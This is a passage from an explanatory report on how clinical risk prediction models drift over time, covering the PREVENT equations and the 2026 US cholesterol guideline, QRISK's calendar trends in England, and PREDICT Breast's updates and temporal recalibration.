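Randomized trials avoid the confounding problem, but van Geloven and colleagues note that these trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. The researchers want developers to state in advance which treatment decision a model will support and which risk it must therefore estimate. In their view, the final test is a trial comparing patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not.

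### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026, eleven American medical societies replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline with the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (dyslipidemia means unhealthy levels of fats in the blood), by Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues. The new guideline recommends the PREVENT equations instead of the PCE and uses lower boundaries for each category of ten-year risk.

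| Category | 2018, with the PCE | 2026, with PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more |

Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a condensed edition, gives the reasons. PREVENT's estimates are usually 40% to 50% lower than the PCE's for the same person. A PREVENT threshold of 3% would lead doctors to consider statins for about as many people as a PCE threshold of 5%. In trials of people without cardiovascular disease, statins did more good than harm at ten-year event rates of 3% or more.

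Lower thresholds make up for lower predictions on average, including any part of the fall due to statins, but they cannot correct errors that differ between patients. Such errors arise when doctors treat some groups much more than others. The argument from trials also depends on which risk the 3% describes. If it is the event rate in people who did not receive a statin, it is a risk without treatment, whereas PREVENT's estimate is closer to risk under current care. Some people with a PREVENT risk just below 3% would then have an untreated risk above the threshold. The guideline appeared six months after Lee and colleagues' study, but it draws on evidence only up to late 2024.

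Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that using PREVENT with the old treatment thresholds would have reduced the number of Americans taking or recommended statins by 14.3 million. Together with a smaller reduction in blood pressure treatment, this could have caused 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. They calculated the harm by applying the drugs' relative benefits to each person's PREVENT risk, so the true figure would be higher if PREVENT underestimates risk without treatment.

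Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, repeated the analysis with the new thresholds, using survey data on 24,199 people who represent about 180 million adults aged 30 to 79. The result depends on which class of recommendation is counted. Class 1, the strongest, now covers people with a PREVENT risk of at least 5%, instead of a PCE risk of at least 7.5%. Under Class 1 recommendations alone, 3.0 million fewer adults would be taking or recommended statins. Switching equations removed 10.4 million people, and lowering the threshold brought back 7.4 million.

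The net figure combines a loss of 3.5 million recommendations among men with a gain of 0.6 million among women. The share of Black adults taking or recommended statins fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults, probably because PREVENT, unlike the earlier equations, does not use race to assign Black patients a higher risk. Adults aged 76 to 79 gained 2.1 million recommendations because the old guideline did not apply its risk thresholds beyond age 75.

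*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations in MESA* applied both guidelines to 6,098 participants. Of those who would no longer be recommended a statin, 4.9% had an event over a median of ten years, close to the new 5% threshold. But this is their risk under current care, and if some of them started statins during those years, their risk without treatment would have been higher.

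Class 2 recommendations are weaker and apply to more people. They cover anyone with a ten-year PREVENT risk of at least 3%, and adults aged 30 to 59 with either an LDL cholesterol of 160 to 189 mg/dL or a 30-year risk of at least 10%. When these people are counted, the number taking or recommended statins rises from 86.2 million under the old guideline to 107.0 million under the new one, or 59% of adults aged 30 to 79.

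Most of the increase comes from the 30-year criterion, which most people aged 40 to 59 meet. The 30-year predictions are the hardest to check because PREVENT's data cover an average of 4.8 years per person. Lee and colleagues tested only the ten-year estimates. People also have far more time to start a statin over 30 years, so the difference between risk under current care and risk without treatment could be larger than it is over ten.

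## QRISK in England: yearly updating and a falling rate of heart disease

English doctors use a model called QRISK when deciding whether to offer a statin. Its developers began updating it yearly in 2008, whereas American doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations for a decade before a replacement appeared. The University of Oxford (2024) reports that the health service assesses more than 5 million patients a year with QRISK. Heart disease became rarer throughout the years QRISK's data cover, so a model fitted to all those years together can still predict far too many cases, even if it is updated yearly.

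### What QRISK predicts

QRISK estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. It counts heart attacks, strokes caused by a blocked artery, angina and transient ischaemic attacks ("mini-strokes"), a broader range of conditions than the American equations cover. In England, people qualify for a statin at a risk of 10% or more.

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, built the third version from the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 general practices. The data ran from January 1998 to December 2015, and nobody had cardiovascular disease or took a statin at entry. During follow-up, 363,565 patients developed the disease. The team fitted separate equations for women and men using Cox regression, which models the rate of new disease over time:

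h(t) = h0(t) × exp(β1X1 + β2X2 + …)

Here h(t) is the rate for a patient t years after entering the data, h0(t) is the baseline rate, and the X's are predictors such as age, ethnicity, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and neighbourhood deprivation.

The previous version, QRISK2, appeared in 2008. Each year its developers re-estimated it on the latest version of their database, QResearch. They also extended the age range from 35–74 to 25–84, recorded smoking at five levels instead of two, and took deprivation scores from the 2011 census. They found more cases by linking practice records to hospital admissions. These changes were partly meant to reflect the declining incidence of cardiovascular disease.

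### Why another year of data does not remove the drift

In the Cox equation, t is the time since a patient entered the data, not the calendar date, so a patient who entered in 1998 and one who entered in 2014 share the same baseline. If disease became rarer in between, the fitted baseline averages old and new rates and is too high for somebody assessed today.

In this example, the rate of new disease starts at 100 and falls by 4% a year, and the data cover every year equally. The table compares the average rate, which the model reflects, with the rate when the data end.

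| Data used | Average rate | Rate at the end | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 70.8 | 48.0 | 48% |
| 19 years (new year added, none dropped) | 69.6 | 46.0 | 51% |
| 18 years (new year added, oldest dropped) | 68.0 | 46.0 | 48% |
| Latest 5 years only | 51.1 | 46.0 | 11% |

Adding a year of data lowers the predictions, but the true rate falls faster, so the overprediction grows slightly. Dropping the oldest year at the same time stops the overprediction from growing but doesn't reduce it. A model fitted to a five-year window overpredicts much less, but the window contains nobody followed for ten years.

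Real data are weighted more heavily towards earlier years. Most people already registered with a practice in January 1998 entered the QRISK3 data on the first day. Only 2.14 million of the 7.89 million people had ten years of follow-up, and these had all entered by the end of 2005.

The usual validation cannot detect this problem. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested QRISK3 on 2.67 million patients from 328 other practices over the same years, so the test patients had the same mix of old and new rates. Predicted and observed risks agreed closely within each tenth of predicted risk. On average, the model even appeared to underpredict, with 4.7% predicted and 5.8% observed in women, perhaps because young, healthy people change practices more often and drop out of the observed figure sooner.

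Independent tests also used data from earlier years. NICE's 2023 *Evidence review for CVD risk assessment tools* reports that three early versions of QRISK2 were well calibrated except in the tenth of patients at highest risk. That finding comes from a validation published in 2012, so any patient followed for ten years had entered by 2002.

### Adding the date to the model

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured the trend in another collection of English practice records, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink. They had 3.86 million patients from the same years as QRISK3, with linked hospital and death records. They built a series of models, each with more information than the one before, starting with QRISK2's predictors, then QRISK3's, then others such as anxiety and alcohol abuse. The next model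 added T, the date on which the patient entered the data:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(βT × T + β1X1 + β2X2 + …)

The estimate of exp(βT) was 0.96 for both sexes. This means that a patient who entered a year later than another with the same predictors had a 4% lower rate of disease, a difference that compounds to half the rate over 17 years.

Adding the date to the model hardly changed discrimination. Harrell's C, a version of the c-statistic for outcomes that occur at different times, stayed at 0.87 for women and 0.84 for men. But many individual predictions changed a great deal. Among patients registered in January 2016 whose predicted risk had been at or above the 10% treatment threshold, modelling the trend moved 62% of women and 51% of men below it. In test patients drawn from all years, it moved only about one in ten below the threshold. Predictions made without the date had been roughly right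 on average for the all-years group, whereas everyone assessed in 2016 was at the low end of the trend.

The fullest model also allowed for region, and it filled in missing measurements with more realistic values than the averages the QRISK calculator uses. It moved 64% of the women and 52% of the men below 10%. Pate and colleagues estimated that a model with QRISK2's predictors would put 6.65 million people in England at 10% or more, and that almost 4 million of them would no longer qualify for a statin under the fullest model.

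### Did statins cause the fall?

Adding the date to QRISK would lower its predictions, and whether that makes them more accurate depends on why heart disease became rarer. If the decline comes from changes that reach everybody, such as less second-hand smoke, the lower predictions are right and the old ones lead to unnecessary treatment. If it comes from growing use of statins, the lower predictions understate risk without treatment, as PREVENT's probably do, and some people who need a statin would not be offered one.

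In the 2019 study, the rate of disease among people taking statins fell by about 6% a year, faster than in the main cohort. This suggests that wider prescribing was not the whole explanation, since it should have left the rate among people already on statins unchanged. Adjusting for their QRISK2 scores at the start of treatment barely altered the result, although higher doses or better adherence could still have contributed to the fall.

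Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, then examined the question with the same 3.86 million patients. They used the 3.05 million who entered before 2010 as the development cohort, ignoring anything that happened to them from 2010 onwards, and the other 0.80 million for temporal validation. Because the data ended in 2015, they predicted five-year risk instead of ten-year risk.

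A Cox model with QRISK3's predictors fitted the earlier patients well but predicted far too much disease in the later ones. The predictors include age, smoking and existing illnesses, so a healthier case mix could not explain the excess. Adding the entry date as a predictor removed most of the excess, though the new model predicted slightly too little disease in the second-highest tenth of risk.

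To isolate the effect of statins, the team used a marginal structural model, the weighting method that Sperrin and colleagues had proposed for treatment drop-in. Every six months, they recorded whether each patient had started a statin and how the predictors had changed. The weighted model estimates the risk for a patient who never starts a statin. If statins begun during follow-up had caused the whole trend, adding the entry date to this model would not have changed its predictions. The table shows the average five-year risk the weighted model predicted for the later patients, alongside the results of an ordinary model.

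| | Without trend | With trend | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary model | 1.28% | 0.83% | 35.7% |
| Women, adjusted for statins | 1.29% | 0.86% | 33.2% |
| Men, ordinary model | 1.91% | 1.27% | 33.3% |
| Men, adjusted for statins | 1.94% | 1.31% | 32.7% |

(The article's abstract swaps two of the reductions.)

Adjusting for statins made the reduction 2.4 percentage points smaller in women and less than one point smaller in men. In the model, starting a statin cut the rate of disease by an estimated 19% to 29%, in reasonable agreement with trials.

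Pate and colleagues point out that only 1% to 2% of these patients started a statin each year, too few to lower the overall rate by a third. Statin use was higher among older people. Xu, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, found that about 20% of a group aged 40 to 85 in 2006 started a statin during follow-up. Even if those people would otherwise have had half of all the heart attacks and strokes, and statins had prevented a quarter of these from the first day, the total would have fallen by only 12.5%.

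### Remaining doubts about the trend

Statins could have affected the figures in a way the weighting does not correct. The study excluded people who were taking statins at entry. As prescribing spread, this would have removed more of the patients doctors worried about, sometimes for reasons the model doesn't include. Those who remained may have been healthier than earlier patients with the same predictors.

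The later patients also entered the data differently. Anyone registered for a year by January 1998 entered then, so those who entered after 2010 were mainly people who had recently turned 25 or changed practice. Their average age was 37, compared with 43 for men and 45 for women in the earlier group. If people who change practice are healthier than people of the same age who stay, that explains part of the apparent trend. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because a national study cited by Pate and colleagues found that hospital admissions for heart attacks fell by 5% a year between 2002 and 2010.

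Changes in recording are another possible cause of the fall. English practices receive payments for recording certain information, so their coding can change when the payments do. Pate and colleagues consider hospital and death records less vulnerable to such changes. In the QRISK3 data, about 26% of cases appeared only in practice records. If the proportion was similar here, the total would have fallen by less than a third even if practices had stopped recording those cases altogether.

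Data linkage can distort a trend in either direction. When developers add hospital records to a database, they find more cases, and disease seems to become more common. Without the link, a model can appear to overpredict even if its estimates are right. Recording of the predictors also changed. Smoking status was missing for 41% of the earlier men and 10% of the later ones, and cholesterol was missing for more than half of both groups. The weights rely on changes in these measurements, so the adjustment for statins is less exact than it appears in the table.

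The study did not test other drugs. Blood pressure medicines may explain some of the fall, but that would justify leaving out the trend only if doctors used the model to decide whether to prescribe them. For a decision about statins, a patient's risk really is lower if good blood pressure treatment has reduced it.

Pate and colleagues wanted other researchers to reproduce the result in a different database before anyone changed QRISK. They also pointed out that QRISK's developers sometimes drop old data because rates have changed, yet inconsistently treat the rate as constant within the years they keep.

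### Would the trend still hold?

A model with a calendar term assumes that the trend will continue. A ten-year prediction made in January 2016 runs to the end of 2025, but the most recent patients in the data had been followed for only a year or two. At Wythenshawe Hospital, a heart surgery model that extended a three-year trend did worse than one that was never updated.

England's progress stalled. According to the UK government's *Cardiovascular disease (CVD) modern service framework (MSF)* (2026), the death rate from heart disease and stroke among people under 75 fell from just under 100 per 100,000 in 2006 to just over 60 in 2020, or about 3.5% a year. It then rose to almost 70 in 2022 and was about 66 in 2024, compared with about 53 if the earlier trend had continued. These figures count deaths rather than new cases and include the pandemic, so they don't show exactly how wrong an extended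 QRISK trend would have been. They do show the danger of building a 4% annual fall into a model and not updating it. Re-estimating the baseline from recent follow-up, as Booth and colleagues did for colon cancer, avoids having to forecast a trend.

### Newer data in QR4

In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) built a new model, QR4, from newer data on 9.98 million adults in England, covering 2010 to 2021. QR4 adds predictors such as chronic lung disease, Down syndrome and several cancers, and it allows for the chance that a patient will die of something else first.

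The team compared QR4 with QRISK3 in 3.25 million other English patients. Switching to QR4 moved 81,146 of them from above the 10% risk threshold to below it, and 3,554 from below to above. Most of the downward moves came from the newer data rather than the new predictors. When the team refitted QRISK3's predictors to the 2010–2021 records, switching from the refitted model to QR4 moved 12,791 people below 10%.

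This supports Pate and colleagues' finding that the older data made predictions too high, although the article's own calibration results conflict. According to its text and plots, QR4 was well calibrated in England and QRISK3 overpredicted at higher risks. In its table of statistics, however, QRISK3 has almost perfect calibration slopes of 1.00 in women and 1.01 in men, while QR4 has slopes of 0.87 and 0.90. Discrimination improved very little with QR4, from 0.862 to 0.864 in women.

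QR4 averages over a shorter period but doesn't model a trend within it. If the rate of new cases fell by a steady 4% a year, a model averaging over 12 years would overestimate risk by 29% on the day the data end. The actual overestimate is probably smaller if the decline in new cases has slowed, as the decline in deaths has.

### From publication to the doctor's screen

NICE recommended QRISK3 in May 2023, six years after it was published. According to NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained*, a review in January 2018 found that NICE's guidance needed to cover the new version, but an update was not expected until 2023. In *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), NICE recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 but accepts that doctors may need to use QRISK2 until their computer systems include QRISK3.

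GP record systems were slow to move from QRISK2 to QRISK3. In March 2023 Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported that the record system EMIS would remove its built-in QRISK2 calculator from June. According to the PDA, a pharmacists' association, EMIS agreed after talks with NHS England and the medicines regulator to keep the calculator until 2024, but had no date for adding QRISK3. In September 2025 QRISK2 briefly disappeared from EMIS.

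Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* covers that episode, with figures from the British Medical Association, the doctors' union. In 2023/24, doctors calculated 92% of scores with QRISK2, about 8 million in all. For the rest they used the QRISK3 website, entering 22 pieces of information for each patient. The union attributed the delay to apparent concerns about funding and liability. NHS England gave no timetable.

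A month later, in October 2025, NICE removed its reference to the online calculator because healthcare professionals should not use it for direct patient care, according to NICE's *Update information* (2023).

By 2026 access to QRISK3 depended on a practice's software. Cegedim Healthcare's *QRISK3 CVD Risk Calculator* describes a version that doctors can open from within the Vision record system, and Primary Care IT's *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS* describes an add-on for EMIS. NICE's guideline still recommended QRISK3 with the same allowance for QRISK2, and in April 2026 NICE's *Quality statement 1* still accepted QRISK2 from practices whose systems lacked QRISK3.

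The delay matters most for patients with the conditions that QRISK3 added. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues give the example of a 48-year-old man who smokes lightly, has migraines and takes corticosteroids. His risk is 6.4% with the 2017 version of QRISK2 and 11% with QRISK3, so he would qualify for a statin only under the newer model. Switching to QRISK3 does little to correct drift, however, because the team fitted both models to the same 1998–2015 data. Each gave 17.2% of the validation patients a risk of 10% or more.

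QR4, which would bring in newer rates, is further from use. Its developers hoped in 2024 that health authorities would adopt it. In July 2025 NIHR Evidence, which publicizes research funded by the health service's research institute, described QR4 as promising but named QRISK3 as the recommended tool. NICE still recommended QRISK3 in 2026.

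## PREDICT Breast: survival estimates from before newer cancer treatment

The calendar term that Pate and colleagues added to their heart disease model lowers everyone's predicted risk by the same proportion each year. But a cancer drug that works only on tumours with a particular feature lowers risk only for patients with those tumours. PREDICT Breast, an online tool for women who have had breast cancer surgery, has had to account for both general improvement and drugs of this kind.

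### What PREDICT Breast calculates

After surgery for early breast cancer, a patient and her doctors decide whether to add hormone therapy, chemotherapy or other treatment. These treatments prevent some deaths but have side effects, and many women would survive without them. PREDICT estimates a woman's chance of surviving 5, 10 and 15 years, with and without each treatment. It uses her age, the size and grade of the tumour, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, and whether screening or symptoms led to the diagnosis.

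PREDICT Breast also uses markers on the tumour cells. ER-positive tumours have oestrogen receptors and usually respond to hormone therapy. HER2-positive tumours have too much of a protein called HER2, which makes them grow quickly. The drug trastuzumab blocks HER2.

Wishart, Azzato and colleagues (2010) introduced the first version in *PREDICT*, using data from fewer than 6,000 women diagnosed in the east of England between 1999 and 2003. At that time, women with ER-positive tumours typically took tamoxifen, and chemotherapy seldom included the taxanes that later became common. Trastuzumab came into general use for early breast cancer only in the mid-2000s. According to *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* (2024), a 2012 update added HER2 status and the benefit of trastuzumab. In *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model*, Candido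 dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues (2017) refitted the model using longer follow-up of the same women. Version 2.2, which was still in Dutch guidelines in 2025, is therefore based on patients diagnosed more than twenty years ago.

### How far the predictions had aged

*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) compares version 2.2 with the new version 3.0, using English cancer registry records from 2000 to 2017. The researchers built version 3.0 with data from women in the east of England and tested both versions with data from women in the West Midlands and the rest of the country. The table shows deaths from breast cancer within ten years of diagnosis.

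| Test patients | Actual deaths | Version 2.2: predicted | O:E | Version 3.0: predicted | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, ER-negative | 810 | 1,022 | 0.79 | 807 | 1.00 |
| West Midlands, ER-positive | 1,509 | 2,040 | 0.74 | 1,600 | 0.94 |
| Other regions, ER-negative | 1,789 | 2,533 | 0.71 | 1,715 | 1.04 |
| Other regions, ER-positive | 2,865 | 4,472 | 0.64 | 2,963 | 0.97 |

Version 2.2 overpredicted deaths by 32% in the West Midlands and by 51% in the other regions. Drift is a likely reason for the difference, because the women studied in the other regions had probably been diagnosed later. Early records from those regions were often incomplete, and Grootes and colleagues excluded incomplete records. Version 2.2 still ranked patients almost as well as version 3.0 in the West Midlands, with a ten-year AUC of 0.782 compared with 0.795.

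Some errors in the older versions did not come from the model becoming outdated. Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, cite a test of an early version in women aged 40 or under. The model underestimated deaths within five years by 56% for ER-positive tumours and overestimated them by 21% for ER-negative ones. The original cohort contained few women that young.

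### Combining registry data with trials

Grootes and colleagues developed version 3.0 on 35,474 women. They fitted one Cox model to breast cancer deaths in ER-positive disease, another to those in ER-negative disease, and a third to deaths from other causes. The breast cancer models have the form

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(β_year × (year of diagnosis − 2000) + β1X1 + β2X2 + … + treatment)

The estimate of β_year was −0.048 for ER-positive tumours and −0.046 for ER-negative ones, so the death rate falls by nearly 5% with each later year of diagnosis and halves over about 15 years. The baseline hazard h0(t) is that of a hypothetical woman diagnosed in 2000. Grootes and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to its estimated values so that the tool could calculate survival at any time after diagnosis.

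The treatment term works differently from the others because the registry data play no part in estimating it. Doctors give chemotherapy mostly to women with dangerous tumours, so a plain comparison in a registry would mislead, as it did for blood pressure medicine in the New Zealand equations. Grootes and colleagues instead took the effects from pooled randomized trials and held them fixed while the computer estimated everything else. Statisticians call such a fixed term an offset. For breast cancer deaths the offsets were:

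| Treatment | Offset | Death rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone therapy | −0.386 | 0.68 |
| Chemotherapy | −0.248 | 0.78 |
| Radiotherapy | −0.180 | 0.84 |

The model counts each death of a treated woman as having happened despite a death rate lowered by treatment. The baseline should therefore describe the risk for women who had none of these treatments, which is needed to decide about chemotherapy.

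Suppose a woman diagnosed with an ER-positive tumour in 2000 has a 20% risk of dying from breast cancer within ten years without chemotherapy. With chemotherapy, her risk is 1 − 0.80^0.78, or 16.0%, a benefit of 4.0 percentage points. For a woman with the same tumour diagnosed in 2015, the death rate is exp(−0.048 × 15) = 0.49 times as high. Her risk is 10.3% without chemotherapy and 8.1% with it, a benefit of 2.2 points. Chemotherapy has the same relative effect in both years, but it prevents fewer deaths in 2015 because fewer women would die without it.

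The Cambridge Breast Unit, where PREDICT originated, usually advises against chemotherapy when the predicted benefit is below 3 points and in favour of it when the benefit is above 5. Between those thresholds, the advice depends more on the patient's preferences. In the West Midlands data, version 2.2 classified 10,053 women as medium or high risk, and version 3.0 reclassified 3,821 of them (38%) as low risk.

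That figure may be somewhat too high. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* (Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline in version 3.0 reflected outcomes averaged across treated patients, despite the offsets. Subtracting a treatment's benefit from such a baseline counts part of that benefit twice. Version 3.1 corrected the baseline later in 2024, which raised both predicted breast cancer deaths and the predicted benefit of treatment.

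The registry did not record which chemotherapy drugs a woman received or whether she had trastuzumab, so Grootes and colleagues assumed a standard older regimen for everyone who had chemotherapy. If later patients survived longer because of newer drugs, the model includes that improvement in the effect of year of diagnosis and underestimates risk without treatment. Other likely causes of the trend, according to Grootes and colleagues, include better organized care, radiotherapy and treatment of relapses, but they can't tell from their data how much each cause contributed.

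### Radiotherapy's harms and smoking

Radiotherapy to the breast also exposes the heart and lungs to radiation. Grootes and colleagues included the resulting harm in the model for other causes of death with another offset, 0.078 for each gray of radiation to the heart. The registry did not record doses, so they assumed a heart dose of 2 gray for every woman who had radiotherapy, which raises her predicted rate of death from other causes by 17%.

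A 17% increase in the risk of dying from other causes matters more for smokers, because their risk is already higher. Suppose two women each have a 10% risk of dying from breast cancer without radiotherapy, and the treatment lowers it by 1.6 percentage points. If one is a non-smoker with a 4% risk of dying from something else, radiotherapy adds 0.7 points to that risk. If the other smokes and has a 12% risk, it adds 1.9 points, slightly more than it takes off her risk of dying from breast cancer.

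Cancer Research UK's *Radiotherapy risks are much higher for smokers* (2017) reports a wider gap between smokers and non-smokers, drawn from the research behind PREDICT's figure. Carolyn Taylor, the Oxford radiation oncologist who led the research, put the risk of death from the side effects of modern radiotherapy at about 0.5% for non-smokers and 5% for smokers, and said the risk for smokers was comparable with the benefit. Stopping smoking at the time of treatment would avoid most of the risk.

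The registry had no smoking records either, so the effect of smoking in the online tool has to come from other research. *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0* (2026) lists smoking status and average heart dose among the inputs added in version 3.0. Entering the actual dose helps because radiotherapy changes too. *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival* (Vreven, Verheul and colleagues, 2025) reports heart doses of 0.80 to 1.82 gray at different Dutch institutions. At 0.80 gray, the risk for the smoker in the example would rise by 0.7 points instead of 1.9.

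### When a drug helps only one kind of tumour

Suppose a hypothetical model has HER2 status as its only predictor. Among 1,000 women, it correctly predicts a 10% risk of death for the 800 with HER2-negative tumours and a 30% risk for the 200 with HER2-positive tumours. A new drug then halves the risk in the HER2-positive group and does not change it in the other. Deaths fall from 140 to 110, and an analyst lowers the model's intercept until it predicts 110.

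| Group | Women | Actual risk with the new drug | Risk after intercept correction | Actual deaths | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-negative | 800 | 10% | 7.7% | 80 | 61 |
| HER2-positive | 200 | 15% | 24.3% | 30 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 11% | 11% | 110 | 110 |

The O:E ratio across all the women is now exactly 1, but the prediction is wrong for every one of them. Before the correction, the model was right for the 800 women whom the drug does not help. It now underestimates their risk, and some may turn down chemotherapy as a result.

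A HER2-positive tumour multiplied the odds of death by 3.9 before the drug was in use, and multiplies them by 1.6 with the drug in use. Correcting the slope as well as the intercept would repair this small model, but only because HER2 is its only predictor. In PREDICT, a lower slope would also shrink the estimated effects of tumour size and lymph nodes in women who never had the drug.

One remedy is to refit the HER2 weight. Another is to keep that weight and add the drug as a treatment, with its effect taken from trials, as PREDICT did for trastuzumab. The HER2 weight then still reflects survival among women not treated with the drug, and the tool can estimate the drug's benefit for each patient.

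Even so, the predictions fit worst for HER2-positive tumours. Vreven and colleagues compared versions 2.2 and 3.1 in 101,282 Dutch women who were diagnosed between 2005 and 2013 and had surgery as their first treatment. They divided the women into 36 groups by tumour type, age and stage. The table shows ten-year survival for six of these groups, all with stage II cancer.

| Tumour | Age | Actual survival | Version 2.2 | Version 3.1 |
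|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-positive, HER2-negative | 50–75 | 78.5% | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| ER-positive, HER2-positive | 50–75 | 78.7% | 76.4% | 79.1% |
| ER-negative, HER2-negative | 50–75 | 67.7% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| ER-negative, HER2-positive | 50–75 | 78.0% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| ER-negative, HER2-positive | Under 50 | 85.3% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| ER-positive, HER2-negative | Over 75 | 33.8% | 42.6% | 46.0% |

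Among women aged 50 to 75 with ER-negative tumours, version 2.2 predicted almost the same survival whether or not the tumour was HER2-positive. Observed survival was ten points higher in the HER2-positive group. Version 3.1 raised predicted survival for all four tumour types in this age group. The prediction for ER-negative, HER2-positive tumours became more accurate but was still eight points too low, while the prediction for the largest group, ER-positive and HER2-negative, went from almost exactly right to three points too high. This pattern is much like the one in the invented example.

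Trastuzumab is probably not the whole explanation, since the calculation already allowed for it in women who received it. The drug's benefit may be larger than the benefit built into PREDICT, or the HER2 weight may have been too high from the start. Vreven and colleagues also had to exclude women who had drug treatment before surgery, and the remaining women may not be typical.

Across all 101,282 women, the update made little difference to the accuracy of the average prediction. Actual ten-year survival was 76.8%, while version 2.2 predicted 75.2% and version 3.1 predicted 78.7%. But the newer version was more accurate in most of the 36 groups.

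Lundgren and colleagues found the same weakness in Swedish women aged 25 to 40, diagnosed from 2008 onwards. The average gap between predicted and observed ten-year risk of death from breast cancer was as follows.

| Tumour | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7 points | 4.8 points |
| ER-positive, HER2-negative | 6.7 points | 2.8 points |
| HER2-positive | 20.3 points | 10.6 points |
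| Triple-negative (no ER, PR or HER2) | 8.1 points | 7.9 points |

(PR is the progesterone receptor, another hormone marker.) The ten-year results are uncertain. Only 726 women had been diagnosed long enough ago to be included, and 14 of those with HER2-positive tumours died of breast cancer. The records show chemotherapy for 35% of the 726, compared with 75% of the women in the study diagnosed later. If the registry missed some of the early treatments, PREDICT would have predicted too many deaths for that reason alone. The five-year results, which draw on 1,883 women, are more reassuring, with an average gap of 4.9 points for version 2.2 and 0.7 for version 3.0.

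### Temporal recalibration, step by step

Lundgren and colleagues suggest that re-estimating the baseline could improve PREDICT further. Temporal recalibration, the method with which Booth and colleagues nearly halved the overprediction of colon cancer deaths, does this with data the developer already has. The steps are:

1. Fit a survival model to the full cohort, here everyone diagnosed between 1996 and 2005, to estimate the weights of the predictors.
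2. Use those weights to calculate each patient's prognostic index, the sum β1X1 + β2X2 + …
3. Choose a recent window, here 2004 and 2005, and count only the follow-up time and the deaths that fall inside it.
4. Estimate a new baseline from the window, with the prognostic index as an offset, so that the weights can't change.

The updated model is

h_new(t) = h0_new(t) × exp(prognostic index)

In the third step, each patient enters the analysis at the point after diagnosis they had reached when the window opened, which statisticians call delayed entry. A patient diagnosed in January 1998 enters at the start of the seventh year after diagnosis and contributes no data on the first six, while a patient diagnosed in January 2004 contributes data on the first two years. Together, the patients in the window cover all ten years, although no single patient does.

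An invented three-year example shows how this method estimates long-term survival. Among patients diagnosed in 1996, 10% die in the first year, 8% of the survivors die in the second, and 6% of those remaining die in the third. Their three-year survival is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94, or 78%. During 2005, the death rates among patients in their first, second and third years after diagnosis are 6%, 5% and 5%. Multiplying 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 gives a three-year survival estimate of 85%, before anyone diagnosed in 2005 has lived through a third year.

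A developer could also refit the whole model inside the window, which is called period analysis. In the colon cancer data, this reduced the number of deaths available for fitting from 12,040 to 2,900 and roughly doubled the standard errors of the weights. Temporal recalibration, which keeps the old weights, had almost identical calibration, so refitting the weights made them less precise without noticeably improving calibration. The lost precision would matter more in a small dataset.

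Booth and colleagues then tried the method on a much older model, fitted to patients diagnosed between 1986 and 1995. Its prediction of ten-year survival for patients diagnosed in 2006 was 12 percentage points too low. Adding the next ten years of data reduced the error to 8 points, and using only those newer ten years reduced it to 5. Recalibrating the baseline to 2004–2005 reduced the error to below 2 points, whether the weights came from the earlier or later patients.

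They take this as a sign that the weights had not changed much. This is fairly weak evidence, because average survival depends mainly on the baseline, and the new baseline came from the same window in both cases. They also recommend a more direct check, comparing the weights from the full cohort with those from the window. The weight for a grade 3 tumour was 0.68 in the full cohort and 0.55 (standard error 0.08) in the window. Most of the other weights were closer.

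Temporal recalibration assumes that the predictors' effects are stable. After a drug like trastuzumab arrived, it would spread one group's improvement over all patients, much as the intercept correction did in the two-group example. In the young Swedish women, version 3.0's error was almost four times as large for HER2-positive tumours as for ER-positive, HER2-negative ones, so a single new baseline could not correct both. A developer would have to let the HER2 weight change with the year of diagnosis, or estimate that one weight from patients in the recent window.

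PREDICT's own year-of-diagnosis term has the same limitation, and applying it to recent patients also requires deciding whether to extend the trend past 2017, the last year in the data. For ER-positive tumours, extending the trend to 2026 would lower the predicted death rate by another 35%.

### Newer treatments and missing patients

*External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 221,636 Dutch and 84,928 Swedish women, some diagnosed as recently as 2022. For ten-year mortality, the calibration intercept was 0.13 in the Netherlands, where the model predicted slightly too few deaths, and 0.04 in Sweden. The calibration slopes were 1.01 and 1.05, respectively. In women aged 40 or under, the slopes fell to 0.79 and 0.85 because the model predicted too many deaths among those at high risk.

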